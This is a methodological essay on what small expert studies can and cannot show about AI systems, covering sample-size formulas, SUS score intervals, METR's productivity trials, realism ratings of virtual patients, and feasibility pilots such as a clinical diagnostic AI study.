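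Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested this by having 60 people use the same system, then drawing random sets of five and checking what share of the problems each set had found. Some sets had found 99% and others only 55%. With sets of ten, the worst found 80%, and with sets of 20, the worst found 95%. A team that runs a single test with five people cannot tell whether they found nearly all the problems or only about half.

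Other researchers have found much lower rates than Nielsen expected. In *Reviewing and Extending the Five-User Assumption*, Borsci, Macredie and colleagues (2013) describe an evaluation of four websites with 49 people, which needed considerably more than five to reach 85%, and another study in which the rate was only 35%. They also looked at 50 later publications that cited the 1993 paper. Of these, 31 adopted the five-user rule, often while acknowledging its limits, and 19 criticised it. Nine of the 11 publications from outside human-computer interaction, in areas such as healthcare and car design, adopted the rule.

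Low rates are easier to understand if some problems are harder to see than others. Suppose half of a system's problems are glaring, with a λ of 0.57, and the other half are subtle, with a λ of 0.05. The average is still 0.31. Five people will find about 99% of the glaring problems but only 23% of the subtle ones, or 61% altogether, while the formula predicts 84%. Even 15 people would find only 77%, while the formula predicts nearly all of them. Nielsen and Landauer knew that problems differ and that some tend to occur together, but they kept the simpler formula because it matched their data well for up to 15 people. That is a fair reason to use the formula to describe those evaluations, but not to use 0.31 to forecast results for a new system.

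The case for small tests depends on running more than one. If five people miss a problem, the next five may find it, and by then the team has removed faults that were hiding others. Nielsen gives the example of a website whose visitors get so stuck on trivial faults that they never go far enough to show whether the site is organised sensibly. A second test also shows which repairs failed and which introduced new problems. A single large test can document the old design more completely, but it cannot show what happens after the repairs.

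This argument is convincing for teams that run the later rounds, but it must be a little weaker than Nielsen's figures suggest. He calculated that a second test would leave only 2% of the original problems, but the problems left after the first test are mostly subtle ones, which the next five people will also tend to miss. In the example above, a second round would raise the total from 61% to about 70%.

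The calculation also holds only for people who use the system in similar ways. Nielsen advised testing three or four people from each group when there are two distinct groups, and three from each when there are more. Clinicians and medical students are distinct groups for a simulator that teaches how to break bad news. By this rule, seven clinicians are more than enough to represent clinicians, but they do not represent students. The larger evaluation with students that Hauck and colleagues plan would cover that group and provide the second round of testing that the rule relies on.

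Some purposes need a larger single test. In 2011, the FDA drew on Faulkner's results in draft guidance on testing medical devices. Borsci and colleagues report that the agency recommended 15 people, expecting them to reveal at least 90% of the problems and 97% on average. The guidance concerned validation testing, which happens after the manufacturer has finished the design, when no later round will catch the problems it misses.

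The percentage of problems found also doesn't show how serious they are, because, as Borsci and colleagues point out, the formula counts every problem as equally critical. In earlier studies that Nielsen and Landauer cite, severe problems were much easier to find than mild ones in user tests and slightly easier in inspections. A team should still not assume that the unfound 16% or 39% are all trivial.

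### When the system changes between sessions

All of these calculations assume a fixed list of problems. A misleading button is on the screen for every participant, even if only some have trouble with it. But a generative AI system's output varies between sessions, so two participants may not be testing quite the same thing.

The variation persists even under strict control. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*, Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues (2026) gave three language models 234 written cases about whether an adult could manage their own affairs. Each model had to assign every case to one of five legal categories. About five weeks later, the researchers repeated the exercise in fresh sessions with the same prompts and model versions. Each model's first and second answers agreed closely but not perfectly, with a kappa of 0.87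 to 0.95. Spoken consultations leave much more room for two sessions to diverge than a single choice among five categories, because the model composes every sentence and each reply depends on the ones before it.

For such a system, λ has a third factor, because the fault must occur in a participant's session before the participant can meet it in a form that matters and somebody can notice it. Suppose a simulated patient reveals the diagnosis too early in a third of conversations, and the people present notice half the time. Then λ is about 0.17, and the chance that a study with five participants finds the fault is only about 60%.

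It also becomes harder to tell whether a repair has worked. If a fault has a λ of 0.2, there is a 33% chance that five new participants will not reveal it even if the team has changed nothing, so the team might mistake its absence from the second round for a successful repair. The repair of a misplaced button is easier to check because people can see on the screen that it has moved.

The total number of usability problems in an AI system, N, can grow. Each new kind of question may produce a new kind of wrong answer, so the number of problems found may keep rising as participants are added. Suppliers can also update the underlying model, and the list of problems then describes a version that is no longer running.

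The old method still works for the fixed parts of an AI system, such as menus, buttons, waiting times and the way the system presents its answers. For the generated content, a few experts can identify what kinds of fault occur and which matter most in their profession. It seems sensible to have each expert hold several conversations, to keep the full transcripts, and to run the same inputs through the model many times afterwards, without experts, to count how often each fault occurs. The virtual patient study used fixed scripts, so the formula suits it well, but only for faults in the headset, controls, animation and scripts.

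### Turning ten answers into a score

Researchers usually measure usability with the System Usability Scale (SUS), a questionnaire of ten statements, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the original version, the odd-numbered statements are favourable to the system and the even-numbered ones unfavourable. The researcher subtracts 1 from each odd-numbered rating and subtracts each even-numbered rating from 5, so every statement contributes 0 to 4 points and higher is always better. Multiplying the sum by 2.5 gives a score from 0 to 100.

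A System Usability Scale score is a number from 0 to 100, but it is not a percentage. Researchers usually compare it with 68, roughly the average across a large collection of earlier studies. A system that scores 68 is therefore ordinary and may still have many problems.

The seven clinicians who tried the virtual cancer patient gave it an average usability score of 76.07, with a standard deviation of 12.82. Hauck and colleagues call this score "above-average" or "good". They give no confidence interval, but it can be calculated from these figures. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of participants (12.82/2.65) gives a standard error of 4.85, which is how far the average of seven people would typically be from the true average. For a 95% confidence interval, the standard error is multiplied by 2.45 for seven people, a factor that approaches 1.96 for very large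 samples. The margin is 11.9 points on either side, so the interval runs from about 64 to 88.

With a score of 64 the system would be slightly worse than average, and with 88 it would be among the best. The label "good" describes what these seven people thought, and clinicians in general might still find the set-up mediocre.

*An Agentic AI Framework for Training General Practitioner Student Skills* (De Marez, Van Nooten and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer result from a somewhat larger sample. In the study, 14 medical students questioned two simulated patients aloud through a robotic head connected to a live language model. Their mean SUS score was 80.36 (standard deviation 10.37). With a standard error of 2.77 and a multiplier of 2.16, the same calculation gives an interval of about 74 to 86, all above the benchmark average of 68. De Marez and colleagues describe the usability as excellent,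 which is a bit generous for the lower end of the interval, but it is reasonable to conclude that students like these find the system more usable than average.

The two studies do not establish that the robot patient is more usable than the virtual reality one. The robot's average rating was 4.3 points higher, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 8 points in favour of the virtual reality patient to 17 in favour of the robot. The raters were also students in one study and doctors in the other, and only the students held real conversations.

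Getting a more precise score takes more people than most formative studies can recruit. If scores vary as much as the clinicians' did, a margin of error of 5 points takes about 28 people. Detecting a 5-point improvement after a redesign, with separate groups trying the old and new versions, takes just over 100 people per group for the usual 80% power. Both figures are rough because they rely on a standard deviation estimated from seven people.

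The calculation also assumes a random sample, but these seven clinicians were not chosen at random. If they were unusually patient with new technology, the interval would be centered on the wrong value.

### Does 68 apply to a reworded German scale?

Hauck and colleagues say they used the standard SUS, but they cite a German adaptation of it by Perrig and three colleagues. *Development and Psychometric Validation of a Positively Worded German Version* (2024) describes how Perrig's team rewrote the unfavourable statements so that all ten favour the system, then had 877 people use 12 websites and answer different versions of the questionnaire. The all-favourable version performed best, and Perrig's team recommends it to researchers who do not need negative statements.

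This is good evidence that the German statements measure perceived usability consistently. It doesn't directly show that 68 is the right average for them, because that benchmark comes largely from studies that used the original English wording and tested websites and ordinary software more than virtual reality headsets. Research on other rewordings suggests that changing the wording does little harm to the scale's validity. A shift of a few points is possible. That would matter in a large study, but it makes little difference to the clinicians' result, which has a margin of 12 points on either side.

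The rewording raises the scores of people who agree with everything, which matters in small studies with friendly participants. Someone who ticks "agree" for all ten statements without much thought scores 50 on the original scale, because agreement with the unfavourable statements cancels agreement with the favourable ones. On the all-favourable version, the same person scores 75. If Hauck and colleagues did use that version, their average of 76 is almost exactly what ten "agree" answers would produce. The clinicians may well have meant each answer, but it would be impossible to tell from the scores.

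The choice of raters can matter more than the wording of the questionnaire. In *Integrating Extended Reality Into Primary Care Chronic Pain Programs*, Ferrer Costa, Fernandez Brusco and colleagues (2025) added virtual and augmented reality exercises to group sessions for people with chronic pain in Catalonia. No AI was involved, but both patients and professionals rated the same programme. The average score was 81.4 among patients (interval 75.6 to 87.1) and 59.1 among professionals (interval 51.6 to 66.5). The patients' questionnaire had eight statements instead of ten, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 22 points. The groups also had different roles, since patients put on a headset that somebody had prepared, while professionals had to run the session. A team that asked only one group would have called the programme either excellent or below average.

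A score also doesn't tell a team what to fix. Among the students who gave the robot patient 80 points, six of the 14 found the written feedback too long, the tips that appeared during the conversation got lukewarm ratings, and several wished the patient would react to more than words. De Marez and colleagues learned from these answers what to change. The SUS takes little effort to include and can reveal very poor usability, since a score of 40 from seven experts would be alarming even with a wide interval, but most of the value of a small session is in the list of problems.

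### Feeling faster and being faster

Usability includes effectiveness and efficiency, but the SUS measures only opinions. Even experts can misjudge how efficiently they work. The best-known evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced programmers who had contributed to their large public software projects for five years on average. Each programmer listed real tasks the project needed, mostly bug fixes and new features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers randomly decided, task by task, whether the programmer could use AI tools. Because the programmers had defined the tasks beforehand, using AI could not make them look more productive by leading them to choose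 easier work or split one job into several.

Before they started, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they believed it had cut it by 20%. Across 246 tasks averaging two hours each, AI had increased their time by 19%. Specialists in economics and machine learning were even further off, forecasting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

Becker and colleagues checked 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Many of the factors they identified are specific to this setting, where the programmers knew the code very well and quality standards were very strict, and they warn against concluding that AI is useless elsewhere. The confidence interval is also wide, from 2% to 39% slower. The most important finding for expert studies is that these highly skilled programmers, judging their own work just after doing it, thought AI had sped them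 up when it had slowed them down.

The trial also shows that a few experts can be enough to measure a tool's effect if each of them does enough work. Each of the 16 programmers did about 15 tasks, some with AI and some without, so the researchers could compare each person's work with and without it. Sixteen people would be far too few for a comparison in which half use the tool once and half do not. A hospital could do something similar to the trial by having a dozen pathologists each report 20 cases, with the tool switched on for a random half. That would show fairly well whether the tool saved those pathologists time on similar cases, but less about pathologists elsewhere.

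AI tools have improved a great deal since early 2025, and METR's later results, unlike those of its first trial, suggest that AI saves programmers time. METR (2026) reports a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 programmers. The ten who had returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers even these figures unreliable and probably too low, because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without it, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from 150 to 50 dollars an hour, which probably made people choosier.

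The programmers who felt faster in early 2025 were wrong, but they might be right now. They felt much the same in both periods, so the feeling is poor evidence of actual speed. METR's most recent attempt, a pilot published at the end of November as *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), goes back to a fixed task. Participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster, and the researchers randomly gave them either a newer model or an older one. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Giving everyone the same task avoids the problem of withheld tasks, but the study measures only one kind of work.

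Even a correct estimate of time saved can mislead about usefulness. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in the spring, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped, such as making an interactive display of data that is pleasant to have but not very important. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. METR (2026) also reviewed records of seven of its technical staff working with a coding assistant. It estimated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times on the tasks where they used it, and treats those figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain.

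One person's gains can also be partly lost at later stages of the work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used activity records from 718 companies and found that AI coding tools made programmers more productive at writing code, but only part of the gain turned into finished software. With AI agents, colleagues took longer to review the code and sent more of it back. An expert testing a prototype alone could not notice this delay, because it falls on somebody else.

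Formative studies regularly ask experts whether a tool would save them time or make them better at their work. Their answers can show what they hope for and what would put them off. To find out whether the tool saves time, a team should measure how long tasks take, which is possible even in a session with seven people, and report the times as rough.

### Politeness

People also tend to judge a system more favorably when its maker is in the room. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *“Yours is Better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI*, measured this in 450 interviews in Bangalore. They showed people two versions of a technology and let them believe the interviewer had developed one. People were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer the interviewer's version, even when the two were identical, and five times as likely when the interviewer was a foreign researcher who needed a translator.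 They still preferred the interviewer's version after the researchers had made it obviously worse.

These figures should not be applied to clinicians or lawyers. Dell and colleagues were especially concerned with research among disadvantaged people, who may have good reasons to please a visiting researcher. A senior oncologist has fewer reasons to flatter a university team, but may still not want to disappoint a colleague who has spent a year on a prototype. All seven clinicians told the people who had built the virtual patient that they would have welcomed it as students. Some of that enthusiasm may have been politeness, and the study provides no way to tell how much.

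A larger sample does not help with participants' bias toward a system they think the interviewer built, since Dell and colleagues found it in hundreds of interviews, but changing the procedure can. Someone outside the team can run the session and show the system alongside a rival product, without saying who made either. Comparing two versions by the same team is safer than scoring one, because participants have no reason to be kinder to either. The comparison of two faces in the virtual patient study has this advantage, but the study's SUS score does not.

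Politeness distorts the list of problems less than the ratings, at least when researchers watch people work. A participant may forgive a confusing screen in the questionnaire afterwards, but the recording will still show how long it took to find the right button. Polite people do leave out criticisms in interviews, so it helps to ask for them directly, for example with questions about what the participant would change first or what a less patient colleague would complain about.

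## What does an expert's rating of realism establish?

Clinicians can judge how easy a simulator is to use from their own experience, but to judge how realistic it is, they have to compare it with something else, and questionnaires rarely specify what. One oncologist might compare a virtual patient with her own patients, and another with characters in films. Their ratings measure perceived realism, which is how true to life the simulation seems to them. These ratings don't establish whether the virtual patient actually resembles real patients, or whether practising with it makes anyone a better doctor.

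### What the two questionnaires ask

Hauck and colleagues used one part from each of two questionnaires to rate their virtual cancer patient. *Virtual Human Coherence and Plausibility* (Mal, Wolf and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Virtual Human Plausibility Questionnaire, in which people rate 11 statements from 1 ("does not apply at all") to 7 ("completely applies"). Seven statements concern the character itself, for example "The virtual character behaved as I would expect it to behave". The other four concern how well it fits its virtual surroundings.

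Hauck and colleagues say they used the questionnaire's "realism" subscale, but neither of Mal and colleagues' two groups of statements has that name. They seem more likely to have meant the seven statements about the character, which cover appearance and behaviour. None of the questionnaire's 11 statements mentions speech or emotion. The questionnaire also measures plausibility, which is not quite the same as realism. Mal and colleagues wrote "virtual character" instead of "virtual human" because the word "human" would make people expect a lifelike figure, and a figure doesn't have to be lifelike to suit its setting. They also say that plausibility depends on what people expect of virtual humans, and most of the seven clinicians had little experience of virtual reality to base expectations on.

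The emotion ratings come from the Virtual Agent Believability Scale. Guo, Adamo and Mousas assembled its 36 statements from questions that earlier researchers had asked about virtual characters, robots and game creatures (*Developing a Scale for Measuring the Believability of Virtual Agents*, 2023). The four statements about emotion cover whether the agent seemed capable of having feelings, whether it expressed emotions, whether those emotions were easy to understand, and whether they suited the context.

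Hauck and colleagues wanted to know how easily clinicians could read the patient's emotions, but only one of these four statements addresses that directly. The average of the four is hard to interpret, because a clinician who is sure that no computer program has feelings could reject the statement about feelings and agree with the others. Guo and colleagues write that the scale still "awaits validation", and their formula for an overall score refers to the wrong questions. They also warn that believability is not the same as realism, although realism contributes to believability.

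### Two faces, one score

The patient scored 5.26 out of 7 for realism with both the weak and the strong facial expression. The emotion score rose from 4.82 with the weak expression to 5.11 with the strong one, a small change given standard deviations of 1.54 and 1.24. Only one of the seven clinicians had noticed the difference between the expressions.

A virtual patient can apparently score 5.26 without holding a convincing conversation about cancer. In a later test of the same questionnaire, *From 2D-Screens to VR*, Mal, Wolf and colleagues (2024) showed 26 students a series of virtual figures in a headset. Some were lifelike figures that the team had made by scanning real people. Each stood still for 11 seconds, waved, and never spoke. The scanned figures averaged 5.28 on the seven statements about the character. The comparison is rough because the raters and settings differed.

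The stronger face may have made so little difference because the face does not matter, because the two faces looked too similar, or because the study could not detect a real effect.

At most, the study could show that the difference between emotion settings of 0.6 and 1.0 matters little. The results give little support to the idea that faces don't matter, because both versions showed emotion and no clinician saw a patient with a blank face or one in tears. Hauck and colleagues also cite earlier research in which more expressive virtual faces made people feel more empathy.

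A more plausible explanation is that the clinicians could not see the difference. Six of the seven noticed nothing, and there was a complaint that the patient showed no facial expression apart from blinking. The team chose the two settings in trial runs, where people were presumably watching the face closely, whereas the clinicians were following a conversation about lung cancer. Hauck and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which most people failed to notice that software had altered the nonverbal behaviour of someone they were talking to in virtual reality. But one person in seven noticing is compatible with a true rate of noticing from under 1% to 58%, and a face might affect people who could not afterwards describe what had changed.

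### What seven people could have detected

Each clinician rated both faces, so the appropriate test uses the difference between each person's two scores. The standardised difference is the average of these differences divided by their standard deviation. With seven clinicians and the usual 5% significance threshold, a study has 80% power only if the true standardised difference is at least about 1.3. If the differences follow a bell curve, a standardised difference of 1.3 means that roughly nine in ten clinicians would rate the stronger face higher.

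Few design changes have an effect that large. Researchers usually call a standardised difference of 0.5 medium, and a study with seven people would have only about a 20% chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 80% would take 34 people.

Hauck and colleagues do not report the standard deviation of the differences between each clinician's two scores, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. If the two scores correlated at 0.5, which is a guess, the standard deviation would be about 0.7 points for realism and 1.4 for emotion. The study could then have reliably detected only changes of about 0.9 points or more in realism and 1.8 or more in emotion. In the headset test by Mal and colleagues, 0.9 points was the gap between scanned human figures and wooden mannequins. A stronger expression on the same face would be very unlikely to change realism ratings that much.

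Under the same guess, the 95% confidence interval for the emotion scores runs from 1.0 points in favour of the weak face to 1.6 in favour of the strong one. The data are therefore consistent with the strong face being usefully better, no different, or moderately worse.

More participants would have narrowed that interval, but the two scripts would still have differed in wording and voice. Hauck and colleagues do not report whether each script appeared equally often with each face. If one script always appeared with the strong face, the effects of the face and the script cannot be separated. If the team mixed the pairings, the differences between scripts added noise to each clinician's two ratings.

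A small extra test could show whether the faces were too similar. The team could play short clips with identical sound and different facial settings side by side, and ask clinicians which patient seems more upset. If they choose no better than chance, they can't see the difference. Each clinician could judge 20 pairs in a few minutes, so seven people would supply 140 judgements, although repeated judgements from one person give less information than judgements from new people. It would be best to run the test in the headset, because the gap between scanned figures and mannequins shrank from 0.9 points to 0.15 on an ordinary screen.

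### The interviews as a source of hypotheses

Hauck and colleagues conclude from the clinicians' remarks on wording, voice, gestures and pauses that experts judge emotional realism as a whole, across speech, voice, face and body. This is a reasonable hypothesis that the questionnaires alone would not have produced.

The comparison made some of these answers more likely than others. The scenes differed audibly in wording and voice, but the faces looked almost the same, so clinicians who looked for a difference would naturally have mentioned what they heard. That doesn't mean voices matter more than faces in general. Neither scene included gestures, so the clinicians were imagining what gestures would add. They may well be right, since animators also tend to consider body movement more important than the face for conveying emotion.

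Several medical students who tried the robot patient built by De Marez and colleagues also wanted it to react to more than words. A team could test this idea by adding body movement to half of the scenes while keeping the words and the recording the same. A second experiment could vary only the tone of voice.

### Ratings of patients that talk back

The clinicians in the virtual reality study heard only a script, but several studies from 2025 included live conversations. For one of the larger ones, *LLM-Powered Virtual Patient Agents for Interactive Clinical Skills Training with Automated Feedback*, Voigt, Sugamiya and colleagues (2025) built an animated patient that can move its limbs on request. They had 18 people carry out a ten-minute neurological examination of its arms, as in a practical exam. They call the 18 "medical professionals", but six were medical students and four were medical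 assistants.

| Study | Who rated the patient | Live conversation? | What they rated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hauck and colleagues | 7 clinicians | No, recorded lines | Plausibility of the character | 5.26 out of 7 |
| Elhilali and colleagues | 4 hospital doctors | Yes, by text, 2 to 5 minutes per patient | Seven statements about the simulation | 3.0 to 4.75 out of 5, depending on the model and statement |
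| De Marez and colleagues | 14 medical students | Yes, spoken, with a robotic head | Overall realism | 3.36 out of 5 |
| Voigt and colleagues | 8 physicians, 4 medical assistants, 6 medical students | Yes, typed or spoken, about 10 minutes | The patient's conversation, movement and reactions, from "poor" to "very good" | 4.38 out of 5 |

These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the systems because they measure different things. The students who gave the robot 3.36 were judging overall realism, while the participants in the study by Voigt and colleagues were judging how good the patient was. A patient can be good for practice without being very realistic. Scales also differ between studies. *Controlled Yet Natural* (2025), a study of a simulated child for training helpline volunteers, measured believability from −3 to +3 and also asked participants which of two versions they preferred. The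 preference is easier to interpret because it needs no outside standard.

The patterns within each study are more useful. In the study by Voigt and colleagues, the patient's conversation scored 4.78, its movement 4.25 and its reactions 4.11. The doctors in the study by Elhilali and colleagues gave high marks for coherent symptoms and believable timelines, and mostly lower ones for emotion and for realistic uncertainty and lapses of memory. Emotion was also among the weaker scores in *An Empirical Evaluation of AI-Powered Non-Player Characters' Perceived Realism and Performance* (2025), where suspects in a virtual reality interrogation averaged 6.16 out of 10 for emotion on the believability scale and 7.69 for overall believability. Language models seem to have been better at the facts of a case than at telling them the way a worried person would. The models in these studies are now well behind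 the best available, so the gap may have narrowed.

Ratings also depend on what people expected. One participant told Voigt and colleagues that the patient "was much more realistic than expected", which partly reflects low expectations. The same patient might score lower as people get used to fluent AI systems.

The four doctors in the study by Elhilali and colleagues gave a 4 or 5 in 81% of their ratings, which made it hard to tell good simulations from mediocre ones. The doctors also barely agreed with each other.

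Raters can agree and still be wrong about what they are seeing. De Marez and colleagues scripted a personality for each of their two patients, with set levels of traits such as extraversion and agreeableness. The 14 students gave broadly similar estimates of these traits and found each patient's personality consistent. But for both patients, their average estimates differed from the scripted levels by at least 0.6 points on a five-point scale for three of the five traits. We cannot tell from the ratings whether the students misread the patients or the model failed to act out its instructions.

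### Likeness to real encounters

Fidelity is measured likeness to real encounters. Researchers could measure it by comparing transcripts of simulated consultations with recordings of real ones, looking at how long patients speak, how often they interrupt, or how many ask about treatment straight after hearing the diagnosis. None of the studies in the table did this. Elhilali and colleagues state that they did not assess whether the simulated patients' answers were realistic, and note that even a wrong answer can be realistic, since real patients forget or hide things.

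Experts can still point out specific differences between a simulation and real life. Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, describe an earlier experiment in which researchers asked GPT-3.5 to play someone with depressive symptoms. The model described its feelings in formal, diagnostic language, which clinicians recognised as inauthentic. A researcher who has never treated anyone might have missed this. Such an objection is more useful to a developer than an average score because other people can check it against recordings of real patients.

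Experts have more trouble judging whether higher fidelity would help learners. In 2012, Geoffrey Norman, Kelly Dore and Lawrence Grierson reviewed 24 studies that compared elaborate medical simulators with simple ones for listening to the heart and lungs, surgical techniques and managing emergencies. Trainees improved with both, and the elaborate simulators had an average advantage of only 1 to 2%. In 2014, Stanley Hamstra and colleagues argued that the word "fidelity" was part of the problem, because it mixes physical resemblance with whether the learner has to do the same things as in the real task, which matters more.

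That distinction is useful for simulated conversations, which the 2012 review hardly covered. A learner practising how to break bad news needs a simulated patient who reacts differently to a kind explanation and a clumsy one, because otherwise the learner can't tell the two explanations apart. The patient's skin probably doesn't need to look perfectly realistic.

### A trial with 94 novice counsellors

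In the trial by Louie and colleagues, 94 learners practised with simulated patients that nearly everyone found realistic. The learners, from the United States and Britain, had some education in psychology, social work or a related field, and less than a year of counselling experience. Experienced counsellors had written the patients, drawing on their own difficult clients. In earlier work, other counsellors had rated how ready each patient was for use in training. Louie and colleagues chose patients that averaged at least 6 out of 7, and few formative studies will get higher ratings from experts.

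In a single 75-minute session, each participant chatted by text with one patient for 10 minutes, practised with a second for 20 and chatted with a third for 10. During the practice, one randomly chosen group also received AI feedback on their replies, with suggested alternatives. Louie and colleagues used software to classify every reply in the first and last chats, then calculated how often each participant showed strong empathy, asked good questions, reflected back what the client said, or made unsuitable suggestions. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

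| Share of the participant's replies | Practice alone | Practice with feedback | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 | +5.4 | 15.0 |
| Strong reflections | +1.4 | +3.7 | 2.3 |
| Strong questions | +2.4 | +6.6 | 4.1 |
| Unsuitable suggestions | −5.9 | −5.5 | 0.4 |

People who practised without feedback became less empathetic. The difference in empathy between them and the feedback group was large (standardised difference of 0.72) and very unlikely to be due to chance. The feedback group improved significantly on reflections and questions, but not by significantly more than the other group, so it is less certain that the feedback caused those gains.

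For each of the three patients, between 88 and 92 of the 94 participants rated authenticity at least 5 out of 7, and the averages were 6.1 to 6.3. These ratings did not indicate that empathy was falling among the participants who practised alone. Their self-assessments did not indicate it either, because they became more confident in their exploration skills, which include listening and reflecting feelings.

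Louie and colleagues think the patients' reactions explain the pattern. The patients were consistently sceptical of suggestions, so both groups learned to make fewer unsuitable ones. But the patients responded in much the same way whether or not a reply was empathetic, so participants without feedback had no reason to keep trying to be empathetic. One of the experts' instructions was for a patient to respond hesitantly to encouragement. Many real clients do this, which may be why the patients seemed so authentic, but it could also have taught beginners that kindness achieves nothing. Louie and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, the patients lacked the kind of realism that novices most needed, and novices were the people least likely to notice its absence.

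The researchers measured skill in conversations with another simulated patient, so the changes may not carry over to real clients. The trial also had no group without AI practice. Everyone seems to have met the patients in the same order, so part of the fall in empathy might be due to the third patient or to tiredness, but neither would explain why empathy did not also fall in the feedback group. Because all three patients scored about equally high for realism, the trial cannot show whether people would have learned less from less realistic ones. It does show that a high realism rating is not enough to ensure that people learn from practising with a simulated patient.

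Opinions were less favourable in a smaller trial reported in *FaciliTrain* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), where 12 people from the MIT community practised leading a group discussion among three AI voices, six with AI feedback and six without. Eight of the 12 found the voices' way of talking too uniform, and one said, "This is how ChatGPT talks". The voices took neat turns, never talked over anyone and showed little conflict. The same participants still valued the structure of the exercise.

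The two groups then used the taught techniques about equally well in a new discussion, scoring 0.63 and 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. Jiang and colleagues rightly call this inconclusive, because with six people per group a study has 80% power to detect only standardised differences of about 1.8 or more. Self-rated comfort fell in the group with feedback and rose in the other, although the feedback group had started more comfortable. Comfort may have fallen because feedback showed people mistakes they would otherwise have overlooked. Jiang and colleagues also cite Rehearsal, an earlier conflict-resolution trainer, as evidence that practice with a language model can carry over to real situations.

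The researchers did not vary how realistic the simulation was in either trial, since both groups in each practised with the same simulated people. Hauck and colleagues could vary the realism of their virtual patient once they have added gestures, by randomly assigning students to practise with or without them. They could give everyone the same feedback and have each student break bad news to an actor afterwards.

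## What can a small study show about feasibility, and why not about benefit or safety?

Before randomly assigning students to practise with different versions of a virtual patient, a team would need to know whether enough students sign up, they finish their sessions and the software keeps working. A small study can answer these questions reasonably well. Researchers also use small studies to argue that a system helps people or does no harm, but a handful of sessions can't support either claim.

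### Feasibility questions and their measures

*Pilot Studies*, from the US National Center for Complementary and Integrative Health (NCCIH), which funds medical research, advises researchers to use a pilot to answer "Can I do this?" and leave "Does this work?" to the full trial. It pairs each feasibility question with something to count. The first five rows of the table adapt its list, and the last three add questions that matter particularly for AI systems.

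| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Can the team recruit the people it needs? | People screened and enrolled per month; share of eligible people who enrol |
| Do participants complete the study? | Share who finish; reasons for dropping out |
| Do they use the system as planned? | Share of scheduled sessions attended; share of set tasks done |
| Are the assessments too much of a burden? | Share of questionnaires completed; length of each visit |
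| Do participants find the system acceptable? | Acceptability ratings; interviews; reasons for refusing |
| Does the system reply quickly enough? | Typical and longest wait, with as many people using it at once as the trial would have |
| Does it fit the work around it? | Share of outputs that the right person reads in time; extra minutes per case |
| How often does it break down? | Share of started sessions that a technical failure interrupts or ends |

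Feasibility measures are useful only if the team defines them strictly. *TeleGlaukos* (Jesus, Cardoso-Teixeira and colleagues, 2026) reports that a web platform for monitoring glaucoma patients between appointments, tested with 30 patients, ran for a year without any technical failure that forced the team to suspend it. A platform could meet that standard even if one session in ten failed.

The platform also included an assistant based on a language model. Jesus and colleagues had not planned to measure how often patients used it or how accurate its answers were, and they did not analyse either. Their pilot therefore supports the feasibility of the questionnaires and messaging, but not of the assistant. At most two people used the assistant at the same time, so its response times are weak evidence of how quickly it would respond in a larger deployment, which the team says would need load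 testing.

### Two studies with live systems

The virtual patient study could not measure most of the AI rows in the table because the clinicians listened to recordings. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) measured several of those rows in a working clinic. Researchers at Google and a Boston hospital tested AMIE, which Google built on its Gemini models. AMIE asks patients about their symptoms by text, then suggests possible diagnoses for them to discuss with their clinician.

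Patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, while a physician watched by screen sharing. The clinician who would see the patient received the transcript and a summary. The team decided beforehand to stop recruiting once 200 patients had consented or 100 had completed a conversation. After the first ten patients, it paused recruitment to check every transcript.

During the study period the clinic had 1,452 urgent care appointments. The team got 140 eligible patients to agree by phone to take part. Of these, 114 started a conversation and 100 finished it (88% of those who started, with a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 93%). System failures ended the study for five patients, or 4% of those who started (interval 2% to 10%). Another seven dropped out because of technical problems on their side or departures from the protocol, and two turned out to have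 concerns that the study excluded. Recruitment was slower than expected, and halfway through the team raised the payment from 25 to 50 dollars.

AMIE also became slow. After 50 patients, the research computers could no longer run it fast enough, so the team replaced the underlying model with a smaller, faster one. Brodeur and colleagues expected this to reduce quality only minimally. Replacing the model was reasonable in a feasibility study, but the results for the 100 patients now combine two systems, with roughly 50 conversations each.

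The transcript often did not reach the clinician in time. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 appointments that took place, and for 16 of those 60 (27%) they had not had a chance to read the transcript or the summary. AMIE was not connected to the clinic's records, so staff had to store each transcript securely and email it. Some clinicians also disliked receiving the transcript outside their preparation time, because they ended up reviewing the same patient twice.

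The clinicians who had read the material found it helpful in 33 of 44 cases, or 75%. That is encouraging, but it means they recorded it as helpful in only a third of the 98 appointments. Missing answers cause the same problem in larger pilots. *Clinician Perspectives on AI-Generated Drafts of Patient Test Result Explanations* (Shah, Nair and colleagues, 2025) surveyed users of a Stanford tool that drafts comments on test results. Only 93 of the 244 users replied, and 85% of those found the tool easy to use. Depending on what the others thought, the true share of all users could be anywhere from 32% to 94%.

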